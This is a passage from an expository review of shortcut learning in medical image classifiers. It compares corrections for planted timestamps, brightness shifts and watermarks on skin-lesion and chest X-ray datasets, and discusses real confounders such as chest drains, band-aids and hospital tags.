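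EfficientNet-B0 remained heavily dependent on the timestamp, with the same estimate falling only from 46% to 37%. The paper doesn't explain why. A single direction at the last convolutional layer may capture only part of the timestamp's effect in this network, or the chosen λ may have been too small. λ was 10⁶ for EfficientNet-B0 and 5 × 10⁹ for ResNet18, but the right value depends on the size of a network's activations and gradients, so comparing the two values doesn't show whether 10⁶ was too small.

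The pattern generally works better than the logistic filter, but for ResNet18 on the brightened hand X-rays, it did worse on the artifact test set. The filter reached 0.74 on that set and 0.73 on the clean one, compared with 0.67 and 0.75 for the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the artifact's direction. That is plausible for brightness, since bones and exposure also affect how bright an X-ray is.

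The results for VGG16 on hand X-rays show why the criterion has to include clean accuracy. The SVM filter raised accuracy on the artifact test set from 0.50 to 0.70 but lowered clean accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69, so the corrected model did about equally well on both test sets. The pattern CAV left a three-point gap between the test sets but was more accurate on both.

Internal measures would have led to some wrong conclusions. On ISIC2019, the logistic filter reduced VGG16's TCAV distance from 0.14 to 0.07, while the pattern reduced it only to 0.10. The filter was the better correction by TCAV, but its artifact accuracy was only 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the pattern. RR-ClArC and TCAV both rely on the gradient, which describes only the effect of a tiny change, so a correction can improve the TCAV score without stopping a real timestamp from changing the model's prediction.

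The relevance share was more informative for VGG16, where the pattern reduced the timestamp's share from 62% to 26% and no filter reduced it below 54%. In ResNet18, the share barely changed, from 30% to 28%, while artifact accuracy rose by 19 points. The experiments with harmless watermarks suggest that heatmaps highlight conspicuous marks whether or not a model uses them. If so, one would expect a successful correction to raise artifact accuracy without changing the share much.

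Pahde and colleagues also tested the method on real artifacts from ISIC2019, pasting band-aids, rulers and skin markers into test images. For VGG16, the pattern CAV raised accuracy on images with the artifact from 0.75 to 0.79 for band-aids and from 0.72 to 0.79 for rulers, but made no difference for skin markers. These artifacts had lowered VGG16's accuracy by only 8 to 11 points before correction, so there was less to correct. Correcting EfficientNet-B0 for band-aids lowered its accuracy from 0.87 to 0.84 on clean images and from 0.82 to 0.79 on images with a band-aid.

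In 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended the tests to VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using medical images from three sources. They applied RRR to artifacts that had a mask and ClArC methods to all artifacts, including brightness. They report that they mitigated the shortcuts in all three kinds of network. Negative activations made it harder to search transformers for shortcuts, but they are less of an obstacle for a CAV, which can include units with either sign.

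### Damage to valid features

ResNet18 lost eight points on clean lesions when the pattern CAV removed most of its reliance on the timestamp. The clean test set has no planted timestamps, so the loss can't come from removing the timestamp as a cue. Either the correction suppressed something the network needs to recognise lesions, or the strong penalty disrupted the fine-tuning more generally.

Pahde and colleagues call the suppression of valid features "collateral damage". It happens when an artifact and a valid feature share a direction. In their example, a network may represent colour patterns in a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone, so removing one would weaken the other.

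P-ClArC is particularly prone to this because it changes every image. In the two-unit example, a clean image with activations (4, 2) becomes (3.2, 0.4), although it had no timestamp to remove, because its natural activations happened to have a large component along the timestamp's direction. Delzer and Bender note that the method preserves performance on clean images only if the artifact's direction is roughly at right angles to those of the valid features, which may not hold when the dataset is small.

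A feature can also be a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. P-ClArC can't separate the two cases because it applies the same projection to all classes. RR-ClArC lets a researcher weight the penalty separately for each class and set some weights to zero. Reactive ClArC instead leaves clean images untouched, but Delzer and Bender excluded it from their comparison because it was too recent.

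A planted artifact lets researchers measure the damage separately. They can apply the same correction, with the same CAV procedure and λ, to the control model. That model doesn't rely on the timestamp, so any drop in its clean accuracy is a side effect. Researchers should also break down the results by class. An overall loss of two points could be a loss of two points in every class, or it could fall entirely on melanomas, which make up 17.9% of ISIC2019 and would then lose about 11 points.

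### Generating counterexamples

Instead of telling a model which direction to ignore, a researcher can show it images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In a one-sided design the training set has none. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues described in papers from 2023 and 2025, generates them. Delzer and Bender explain how it works, using a smile detector that has learned to rely on a bold watermark:

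1. A generator takes each training image and changes it slightly until the model changes its answer. For a face that isn't smiling, it might alter the mouth or make the watermark bolder.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, looks at the result and decides whether the class has really changed.
3. If the mouth now smiles, the model used valid evidence, and the method discards the image.
4. If only the watermark is different, the image keeps its original label of "not smiling" and goes into the training set.
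5. The researcher fine-tunes the model or trains a new one, and can repeat the procedure.

The images from step 4 are faces with a bold watermark and no smile, the combination that was rare or missing. Adding them weakens the link between watermark and label.

The generator is the difficult part because the easiest way to change a classifier's answer is often to add faint noise that no person would notice, which reveals nothing about the cue the model uses. The generator Delzer and Bender used changes images through a diffusion model, a network trained to produce realistic images, and follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier. It is also designed to change only one feature at a time, and a different one on each attempt.

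Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and two methods that don't use explanations, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Group DRO divides the training images into groups by class and cue, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, and gives extra weight to the groups on which the model does worst. DFR retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the valid features and that the last layer merely gives the shortcut too much weight.

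The smallest groups have only eight training images each, so a balanced set of four groups drawn from the same data could have at most 32 images. Group DRO has a different weakness. A large network can memorise the eight exceptions in each of the smallest groups and reach a low loss on them while still relying on the shortcut.

In these conditions, the methods based on explanations generally did better than the other two, and CFKD was the most consistently effective. The comparison is valuable because papers that introduce a method usually compare it with only a few others, on datasets of their own choosing. Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks with mixed results, in which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the specialised corrections. Their own study is not fully independent, since Bender helped to develop CFKD.

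The methods also differ in the data and labels they need. Group DRO and DFR need images from every group, so neither can correct a model using only the data from a one-sided design. The ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without the artifact. CFKD needs no group or artifact labels, and Delzer and Bender report that it has worked even when the cue matched the label in every training image.

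But CFKD needs a teacher who can judge thousands of generated images. Experiments can use an unbiased model as the teacher instead of an expert, which makes them easier to run and repeat, but in practice anyone who had such a model could use it as the classifier. The number of images to judge also grows with the number of classes. Covering every possible change of class for ISIC2019's roughly 20,265 training images would take about 142,000 generated images, seven for each original, and a dermatologist would have to check them all.

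For the methods that need group labels, Delzer and Bender ran each experiment twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and with very small groups. A correction that works with labels recorded during planting may therefore do much worse in a hospital, where someone must first find the affected images.

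### Cleaning the training data

A correction can also remove the artifact from the images themselves. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this with a dictionary, which is a collection of small image components such as pen strokes. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image x as a weighted sum of a few components d_j plus a remainder d_0:

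$$x=d_0+\sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

Most of the weights α_j are zero. The method then calculates how much each component contributed to the model's answer, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does for pixels. If a watermark has its own components, a researcher can subtract them and leave the rest of the image largely intact.

Schnake and colleagues tested this on 5,000 handwritten digits, with a watermark on every training image of a 6. They used three watermark designs: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, and a small signature in the corner. They learned a dictionary of 400 components from the contaminated images, ranked the components by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, and removed the highest-ranked ones. In the test set, 20% of the images had the watermark, spread evenly over all ten digits.

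After this cleaning, accuracy for the stripe came within 0.7 percentage points of a model fine-tuned on watermark-free images. It matched that model for the dotted line and came within 0.2 points for the signature. The best results required removing between 1.0% and 5.8% of the components. Using ordinary heatmaps to remove pixels worked less well and required removing more, between 5.7% and 9.6% of the pixels. Methods that divided the image into patches, waves or wavelets did worse still, and did not improve on the uncorrected model for the stripe or the dotted line.

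The test is less demanding than an artifact test set where every image has the watermark. Only 20% of the images have one, and a tenth of those are sixes, so a model that answered "6" whenever it found a watermark would lose at most about 18 points. For the same reason, an overall shortfall of 0.7 points could mean a shortfall of 3.5 points on the watermarked images.

It is also unclear how the final models were trained. The main text describes training a new model on the cleaned training images, but the supplement describes fine-tuning the original models on cleaned images from the test split, which has only about 500 digits. If the supplement is right and the final test uses the same digits, the models were tested on digits they had already seen, and the results don't show that a newly trained model would avoid the shortcut. The comparison between cleaning methods would be less affected,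 because the same procedure was used for all of them.

Cleaning can also leave a new cue. Schnake and colleagues report a faint trace where the watermark used to be. Every 6 in the training data had a watermark, so every 6 could now have a trace, and a network might learn to detect it. Their heatmaps showed no visible reliance on that region after correction, but inserting traces into other digits would be a stronger test.

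Like RRR, the experiment depended on a mask. The researchers used it to decide which components belonged to the watermark, intending it as a substitute for a person looking through the dictionary. A person might also recognise a component for overall brightness, so the approach could in principle correct for a brightness shift without a mask. For a constant shift, however, this would achieve little more than subtracting each image's average brightness before training.

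### Choosing settings on contaminated data

Every correction has settings, such as the layer, the strength of the penalty, the length of fine-tuning or the number of components to remove. Researchers normally choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on a validation set. If that set also contains the shortcut, this can select a model that still relies on it.

If timestamps are as common in the ISIC2019 validation set as in the training set, about 5 of its 2,533 images are stamped melanomas. Completely removing the reliance could change accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points through those five images, whereas a one-point loss on the other images would mean about 25 more errors. Validation accuracy would therefore be almost useless for judging whether the correction worked, and using it to choose the penalty would favour the weakest one. If most of the biased class had the artifact,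 using validation accuracy would favour models that kept the shortcut.

Pahde and colleagues chose λ on the validation set but don't say which score they used. If they used ordinary accuracy, that might explain some of the weak corrections, including EfficientNet-B0's. Schnake and colleagues report the best accuracy over a range of removal levels on the test set itself. This shows what the method can achieve, but not what someone would get without that test set.

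Delzer and Bender instead decided when to stop fine-tuning by averaging the accuracy of all four groups, so that small groups counted as much as large ones. This favours the right behaviour but is extremely noisy, because with two validation images in the smallest groups, one changed prediction could move the average by 12.5 points. CFKD uses a measure that needs no group labels. It tracks how often the teacher agrees that a generated image has really changed class, and this share should approach 100% as the model stops using the shortcut. However, the teacher must keep checking images.

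With a planted artifact, a researcher can choose the correction's settings in two separate ways. The first uses a validation set with the artifact at its original rate, as in a project where nobody knew about it. The second scores every validation image both clean and with the artifact inserted. The final test images must stay separate from both validation sets. If the correction works only with settings chosen the second way, it depends on knowing the artifact well enough to insert it into new images.

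## What planted artifacts show about medical imaging

In hospital images, tags, tubes, bandages and differences between machines often correlate with a diagnosis. Experiments with planted timestamps matter to medicine only if networks respond to these accidental cues much as they do to planted ones, and few studies have tested both.

### Confounders in hospital images

A confounder is a factor that correlates with the label but is not the condition the classifier should recognise. The hospital is one such factor in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers perform across hospital systems. Pahde and colleagues cite this study as an example of networks predicting which hospital system had produced a scan. Knowing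 the hospital helps a classifier guess the diagnosis because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, describe the cue as a watermark that identifies the hospital.

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A classifier that reads only the hospital's tag would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined images. Within either hospital, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

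*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) summarises two other cases. Winkler and colleagues (2019) found that adding skin markings to photographs of lesions could reverse a network's classification. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned the position in which patients were scanned. Such cues arise easily when the images of sick patients and the comparison images come from different sources, because any consistent feature of one source's images then predicts the label.

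Planted timestamps imitate the text that scanning devices print, and planted brightness shifts imitate differences between scanners. Palepu and Beam planted small symbols on X-rays to imitate hospital tags and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mention preliminary results with real text, in which a breast X-ray classifier did worse once it could no longer use the printed name of the view.

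These imitations copy the appearance of real cues better than their statistics. A device prints its timestamp on images of both sick and healthy patients, so the timestamp predicts disease only if that device's clinic sees more of it. In the example with two hospitals, the busier hospital's tag is on 94% of the pneumonia images and 42% of the others. A one-sided design that puts timestamps on 1% of melanomas and on nothing else is almost the opposite, because the cue is rare but always indicates melanoma. To imitate the statistics of a hospital tag or a scanner, a researcher would need a two-sided design with a high off-class rate.

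### Chest drains and other signs of treatment

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air around it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray usually means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) reported an AUC of 0.87 for a pneumothorax classifier on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

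Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. They used up to 24,000 training images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and drew three samples for each training size. Two data science students labelled the drains in CheXpert, and a radiologist had labelled those in NIH-CXR14. Each test set combined 300 images of pneumothorax with 300 other images, none of which had a drain. The table gives the average AUC for the largest training size.

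| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

With 4,000 training images, the gap between patients with and without drains was about 10 points on CheXpert and about 17 on NIH-CXR14. More training data narrowed it only slightly, to 8 points on CheXpert and almost 16 on NIH-CXR14.

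An overall AUC hides this gap. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one sick patient and one comparison patient, that the classifier ranks correctly. If a share d of the sick patients have drains and the comparison patients stay the same, then

$$\text{AUC}=d\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}}+(1-d)\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

On NIH-CXR14, the same networks would score about 0.78 if 80% of the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.69 if 20% did. A hospital could raise the score just by testing the networks on more patients it had already treated, although a missed pneumothorax is most dangerous for untreated patients.

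The gap is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the drain as well as a planted artifact would. Patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see, or may have been in intensive care, where X-rays look different. The test sets also had no X-rays that showed a drain without a pneumothorax, such as one taken after treatment has re-expanded the lung. A network that treats every drain as a pneumothorax would fail on those images. Drawing a drain into X-rays of healthy lungs would test this directly. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plan to study ways of adding and removing shortcuts, perhaps with image generators, but caution that it is unclear which medical concepts such generators can draw.

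A drain also differs from a timestamp because it has clinical meaning. Its presence makes a pneumothorax more likely, and a radiologist would take it into account. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on the task. A classifier can reasonably use the drain to sort an archive of old X-rays by diagnosis, but the drain is useless for finding patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed, because those patients don't have drains yet.

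Pahde and colleagues similarly distinguish watermarks, which have nothing to do with the patient, from skin markers, which have medical meaning but don't affect the diagnosis. If a dermatologist marks suspicious lesions before photographing them, a network that relies on the ink could score well while only repeating the dermatologist's suspicion. Pacemakers are harder to judge, because a correction that makes a network ignore them might lower its accuracy at hospitals where patients with an enlarged heart are more likely to have one.

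A planted timestamp doesn't pose this dilemma, because any accuracy gained from it is unwanted. A planted test can therefore show whether a network uses a cue like a drain, and how strongly, but not whether it should. That depends on which patients the classifier is meant for and what their images will contain when a doctor needs the answer.

### Band-aids compared with timestamps

Pahde and colleagues made the closest comparison between planted and real cues. They trained three network designs on ISIC2019 with planted timestamps, then separately trained the same designs on ISIC2019 with only the dataset's own accidental artifacts. They tested the second group on images with band-aids pasted onto them.

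The timestamps had reduced the networks' accuracy by 30 to 54 points, and the band-aids reduced it far less. The last two columns of the table give D, the drop in accuracy as a share of the largest drop possible if the cue decided every answer.

| Network | Clean test set | With band-aids | D, band-aids | D, timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
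| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The raw drops make the difference between timestamps and band-aids look larger than it is. According to the artifact labels that Pahde and colleagues used in 2025, band-aids appear only with ordinary moles, which make up 51% of ISIC2019. A network that answered "mole" whenever it detected a planted band-aid would therefore still classify about half of the images correctly, while one that answered "melanoma" for every planted timestamp would classify only 18% correctly. The drop in points is at least six times as large for timestamps as for band-aids, but the effect measured by D is only about three times as large.

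Overall accuracy could also hide a dangerous error. If EfficientNet-B0's entire five-point loss came from melanomas newly labelled as moles, it would miss an extra 28% of all melanomas. Pahde and colleagues don't break the loss down by class, so the true figure could be much lower. In their 2025 experiment on heart recordings, inserting the planted signal into every test recording lowered overall accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94 but raised the false positive rate for the biased class from 0% to 43%.

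Even after this adjustment, the band-aids had a weaker effect than the timestamps, and the reason isn't obvious. Rarity probably doesn't explain it, because only about 36 training images had a timestamp. If the labels are right, the band-aids were also no less exclusive to one class. Rulers appear in all classes, yet VGG16 lost 11 points from pasted rulers and only 8 from band-aids. But EfficientNet-B0 lost 2 points from rulers and 5 from band-aids.

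Three other explanations seem more plausible:

- Band-aids vary more than timestamps, so a network has to learn a more general feature to use them.
- The networks may have had little need for the band-aids. Ordinary moles are by far the largest class, and if a network already recognised most of them, the band-aids would have reduced its loss very little.
- The automatically estimated outlines were imperfect, and a band-aid with a missing half may not trigger a shortcut that a whole one would.

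Pasting in a band-aid can also exaggerate the effect if it covers part of a lesion. Without a control model trained on band-aid-free images, the table can't distinguish the effect of covering a lesion from the model's reliance on the band-aid.

The difference between the two cues looks much smaller in the heatmaps. In ResNet18, band-aids received 26% of the relevance and timestamps 30%, although timestamps reduced accuracy six times as much. Band-aids cover more of the image than timestamps do, and heatmaps tend to highlight conspicuous features.

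A better comparison would be to plant timestamps on images of ordinary moles, at the same rate as the real band-aids, and train the same networks, so that both cues occur equally often in the same class. If the timestamps still had a much stronger effect than the band-aids, the likely reason would be how they look. If the difference disappeared, the choice of melanoma as the biased class would explain most of it.

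### Watermarked chest X-rays and training on reports

Palepu and Beam planted cues to test whether a network relies less on shortcuts when it learns from radiologists' written reports instead of labels. They trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with reports, and tested on CheXpert. Each image had labels for five conditions: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

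Each condition had its own symbol. The program altered each training image with probability 0.9. An altered image had a 0.9 probability of receiving the symbols of all the conditions the patient had. Otherwise it received the symbols of all the conditions the patient didn't have.

A given symbol was therefore on 81% of the images with its condition (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of those without it (0.9 × 0.1). This is a two-sided design with a likelihood ratio of 9. In practice the cue was probably more reliable than that. If a patient has one of the five conditions, a correctly marked image has one symbol and an incorrectly marked image has four. A network could learn that a single symbol is almost always right and that several symbols together are probably wrong.

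Palepu and Beam compared two ways of training the same kind of image network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In supervised training, the network learned to predict the five labels. In image-text training, which follows the CLIP method, it learned to match X-rays with their reports. For each batch of 32 X-rays and 32 reports, the image network turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a second network did the same for each report. Training made each X-ray's list more similar to that of its own report than to those of the other 31. They expected the image network trained this way to ignore the symbols, because the reports never mention them.

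They trained each type once on clean images and once on watermarked ones. The image-text networks couldn't yet classify conditions, so for each condition the researchers averaged the numbers for 50 reports of patients with only that condition and measured how similar each X-ray was to the average. They then fine-tuned all four networks on 1% of CheXpert's training images, roughly 2,200 X-rays without symbols.

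The test images were 234 CheXpert X-rays that three radiologists had labelled by consensus. In the Shortcut version, each condition's symbol was on every image with that condition. In the Adversarial version, it was on every image without that condition. A network that followed only the symbols would have an AUC of 1 on the Shortcut images and 0 on the Adversarial ones. The table gives the average AUC over the five conditions.

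| Training | Original images | Shortcut images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | | | |
| Labels, clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Labels, watermarked | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports, clean | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| Reports, watermarked | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| **After fine-tuning** | | | |
| Labels, clean | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Labels, watermarked | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
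| Reports, clean | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Reports, watermarked | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The symbols barely affected the control networks, which were trained on clean images. The predictions of the supervised network trained on watermarked images matched the symbols almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on clean images hardly changed this, since images without a symbol provide little training signal for changing the network's response to one.

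Training on reports helped, but less than the paper's title suggests. Before fine-tuning, the watermarked image-text network had an AUC of 0.165 on Adversarial images, so it too relied heavily on the symbols. The reports don't mention the symbols, but the symbols still helped the network match an X-ray with a report about the right condition.

The image-text network's large advantage appeared only after fine-tuning, when it scored 0.648 and the supervised network scored 0.012. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the supervised network kept a final layer that had learned to turn symbols into diagnoses, while the image-text network received a new one trained only on clean images. Giving the supervised network a new final layer too would show how much of the difference came from the reports.

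Palepu and Beam's fine-tuned image-text networks were also less accurate than the supervised ones after clean training, scoring 0.812 against 0.867 on the original images. Palepu and Beam write that the image-text networks did as well or slightly better. With 234 test images, some of this gap could be chance, but the figures don't show that the image-text networks did better.

They also compared heatmaps made before fine-tuning. The two image-text networks had similar maps, and the researchers concluded that the networks worked in similar ways even though one had learned from watermarked images. That conclusion is inconsistent with the networks' AUCs on Adversarial images, which were 0.737 and 0.165. Anyone who had judged by the heatmaps would have missed the shortcut.

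Medical models pretrained on images and text have grown a great deal since 2022, so we can't infer how a current one would perform from these numbers. A newer design doesn't guarantee protection. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CheXpert after brightening 10% of the cardiomegaly images. When they brightened every test image, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.25, while VGG16's fell from 0.83 to 0.52. The transformer then labelled 97% of the patients without cardiomegaly as having it. But it had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so this doesn't show what pretraining on millions of medical images and reports would do.

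Researchers could run a planted test on such a model without access to its pretraining data. They would plant a symbol in the images used for fine-tuning and compare the model with a control, as they would for any classifier. If the model answers in sentences, they could ask it the same question about each image with and without the symbol, and count how often the symbol changes the diagnosis. This test would reveal shortcuts learned during fine-tuning. To find shortcuts from pretraining, they would have to guess the cue, such as a particular hospital's tag, and insert it into the images.

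### Are planted cues too easy?

A white timestamp is arguably unlike the confounders that cause problems in hospitals. It looks the same every time, it has a sharp outline, and its only connection with the disease is the one the researcher created. A method that finds or removes it may fail on a drain or a faint difference between scanners.

Some real cues in these studies, though, were easier for networks to distinguish than planted ones. When Pahde and colleagues ranked images along a concept direction in VGG16, planted brightness was easier to find than real pacemakers, but real band-aids and rulers were easier to find than planted timestamps. Across four layers, the AUC was 1.00 for band-aids, 0.99 or 1.00 for rulers, 0.93 to 0.98 for timestamps and 0.96 to 0.98 for planted black circles. People may have labelled mainly the obvious band-aids and rulers, which would make the real cues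 look easier to find than they are.

The stronger part of the objection is that a planted artifact isn't linked to disease in the way a real one is. If a researcher stamps melanomas at random, the timestamp is independent of the size of the lesion, the patient's age and the clinic that took the photograph. But a drain may be associated with a severe pneumothorax, intensive care and a patient lying down, all at once. A randomly assigned timestamp is therefore a poor test of whether correcting for drains would also damage a network's ability to recognise a severe pneumothorax.

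Researchers can also plant the overlap, for example by stamping 30% of large melanomas and 2% of small ones, or by putting the stamp mainly on images from one clinic. The cue would then be harder to separate from the disease, but researchers would still know which images were altered because the program records each one. None of the medical datasets that Pahde and colleagues built use this design, which would answer the objection better than a more realistic stamp.

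The main argument for planted cues is that tests on real cues depend on uncertain labels. The two students who labelled the drains in CheXpert had no experience with medical images and discarded cases they couldn't agree on. Pahde and colleagues found rulers and pacemakers in images whose labels didn't mention them. If a "no drain" group contains some drains, the measured gap between the groups will usually be too small. If a method flags an unlabelled ruler, that correct detection counts as a mistake.

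This reply justifies planting artifacts, but it doesn't mean the results transfer to hospitals. Failure on a planted cue is more informative than success. If a search method misses a timestamp that is known to change a network's predictions, there is little reason to trust it to find cues that nobody has identified. Success shows only that the method can work when a cue has the same appearance, frequency and relation to the disease as the planted one.

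### Testing before clinical use

Hospitals often rely on external data, meaning images from a different source than the training images. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recommends testing on unfamiliar data and notes that failure there may indicate a shortcut. Unlike planting, external data can expose a problem that nobody thought to test for.

But a lower score doesn't show what caused it. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76. The AUC fell to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The first set covered February 2020 to February 2021, and the second ran until January 2022. The network may have used a shortcut that no longer worked, but the patients, the virus or the way staff took X-rays could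 also have changed. To investigate the drop, the researchers retrained and fine-tuned the network on the second set, tried a penalty on large weights, and divided the training data differently 200 times, which can show whether the original split was lucky.

External data can also miss a shortcut completely. Palepu and Beam trained a supervised network on watermarked MIMIC-CXR images. With symbols on the wrong images, its AUC was 0.001, but on unmarked X-rays from CheXpert it was 0.872, slightly better than the clean control's 0.866. The CheXpert result would have made the network look ready for use at a new hospital, but those images had no symbols, so they couldn't show how the network would respond to them.

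External data can also mislead when it contains the same shortcut as the training data. Doctors at both hospitals insert drains for the same reason, so drains and the disease occur together in both collections. The network's overall score is lower on NIH-CXR14, but it still includes correct answers that come from recognising treated patients. Only separate scores for patients with and without drains show how poorly the network does on those without. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that DeGrave and colleagues similarly concluded that testing COVID-19 classifiers on external data is not enough to establish that they are reliable.

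An insertion test fills part of this gap and doesn't require training a new network. If a hospital's X-rays have a tag in the corner, its staff can add the tag to images from elsewhere, replace the tag on their own images with another hospital's, and count how many of the classifier's answers change. If many change, that would be a reason to delay using the classifier, provided that the tag doesn't cover anything important. If few change, the classifier doesn't rely much on this tag in this position, but the scanner's brightness or the patient's posture could still affect its answers.

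Planting a cue in the training data tests the development process instead. A developer secretly adds a symbol to a copy of the training data, trains the classifier as usual and submits it for the normal safety review. If the reviewers approve a network that depends on the symbol, they could also approve one that depends on a real hospital tag. The developer can vary the symbol's frequency to see how common a cue has to be before the reviewers notice it. This test doesn't show which real confounders are in the original data or how often they will occur at the next hospital. To learn that, someone has to examine the images, ask the clinicians how they took them, and report results separately for each site and for patients with and without visible signs of treatment.
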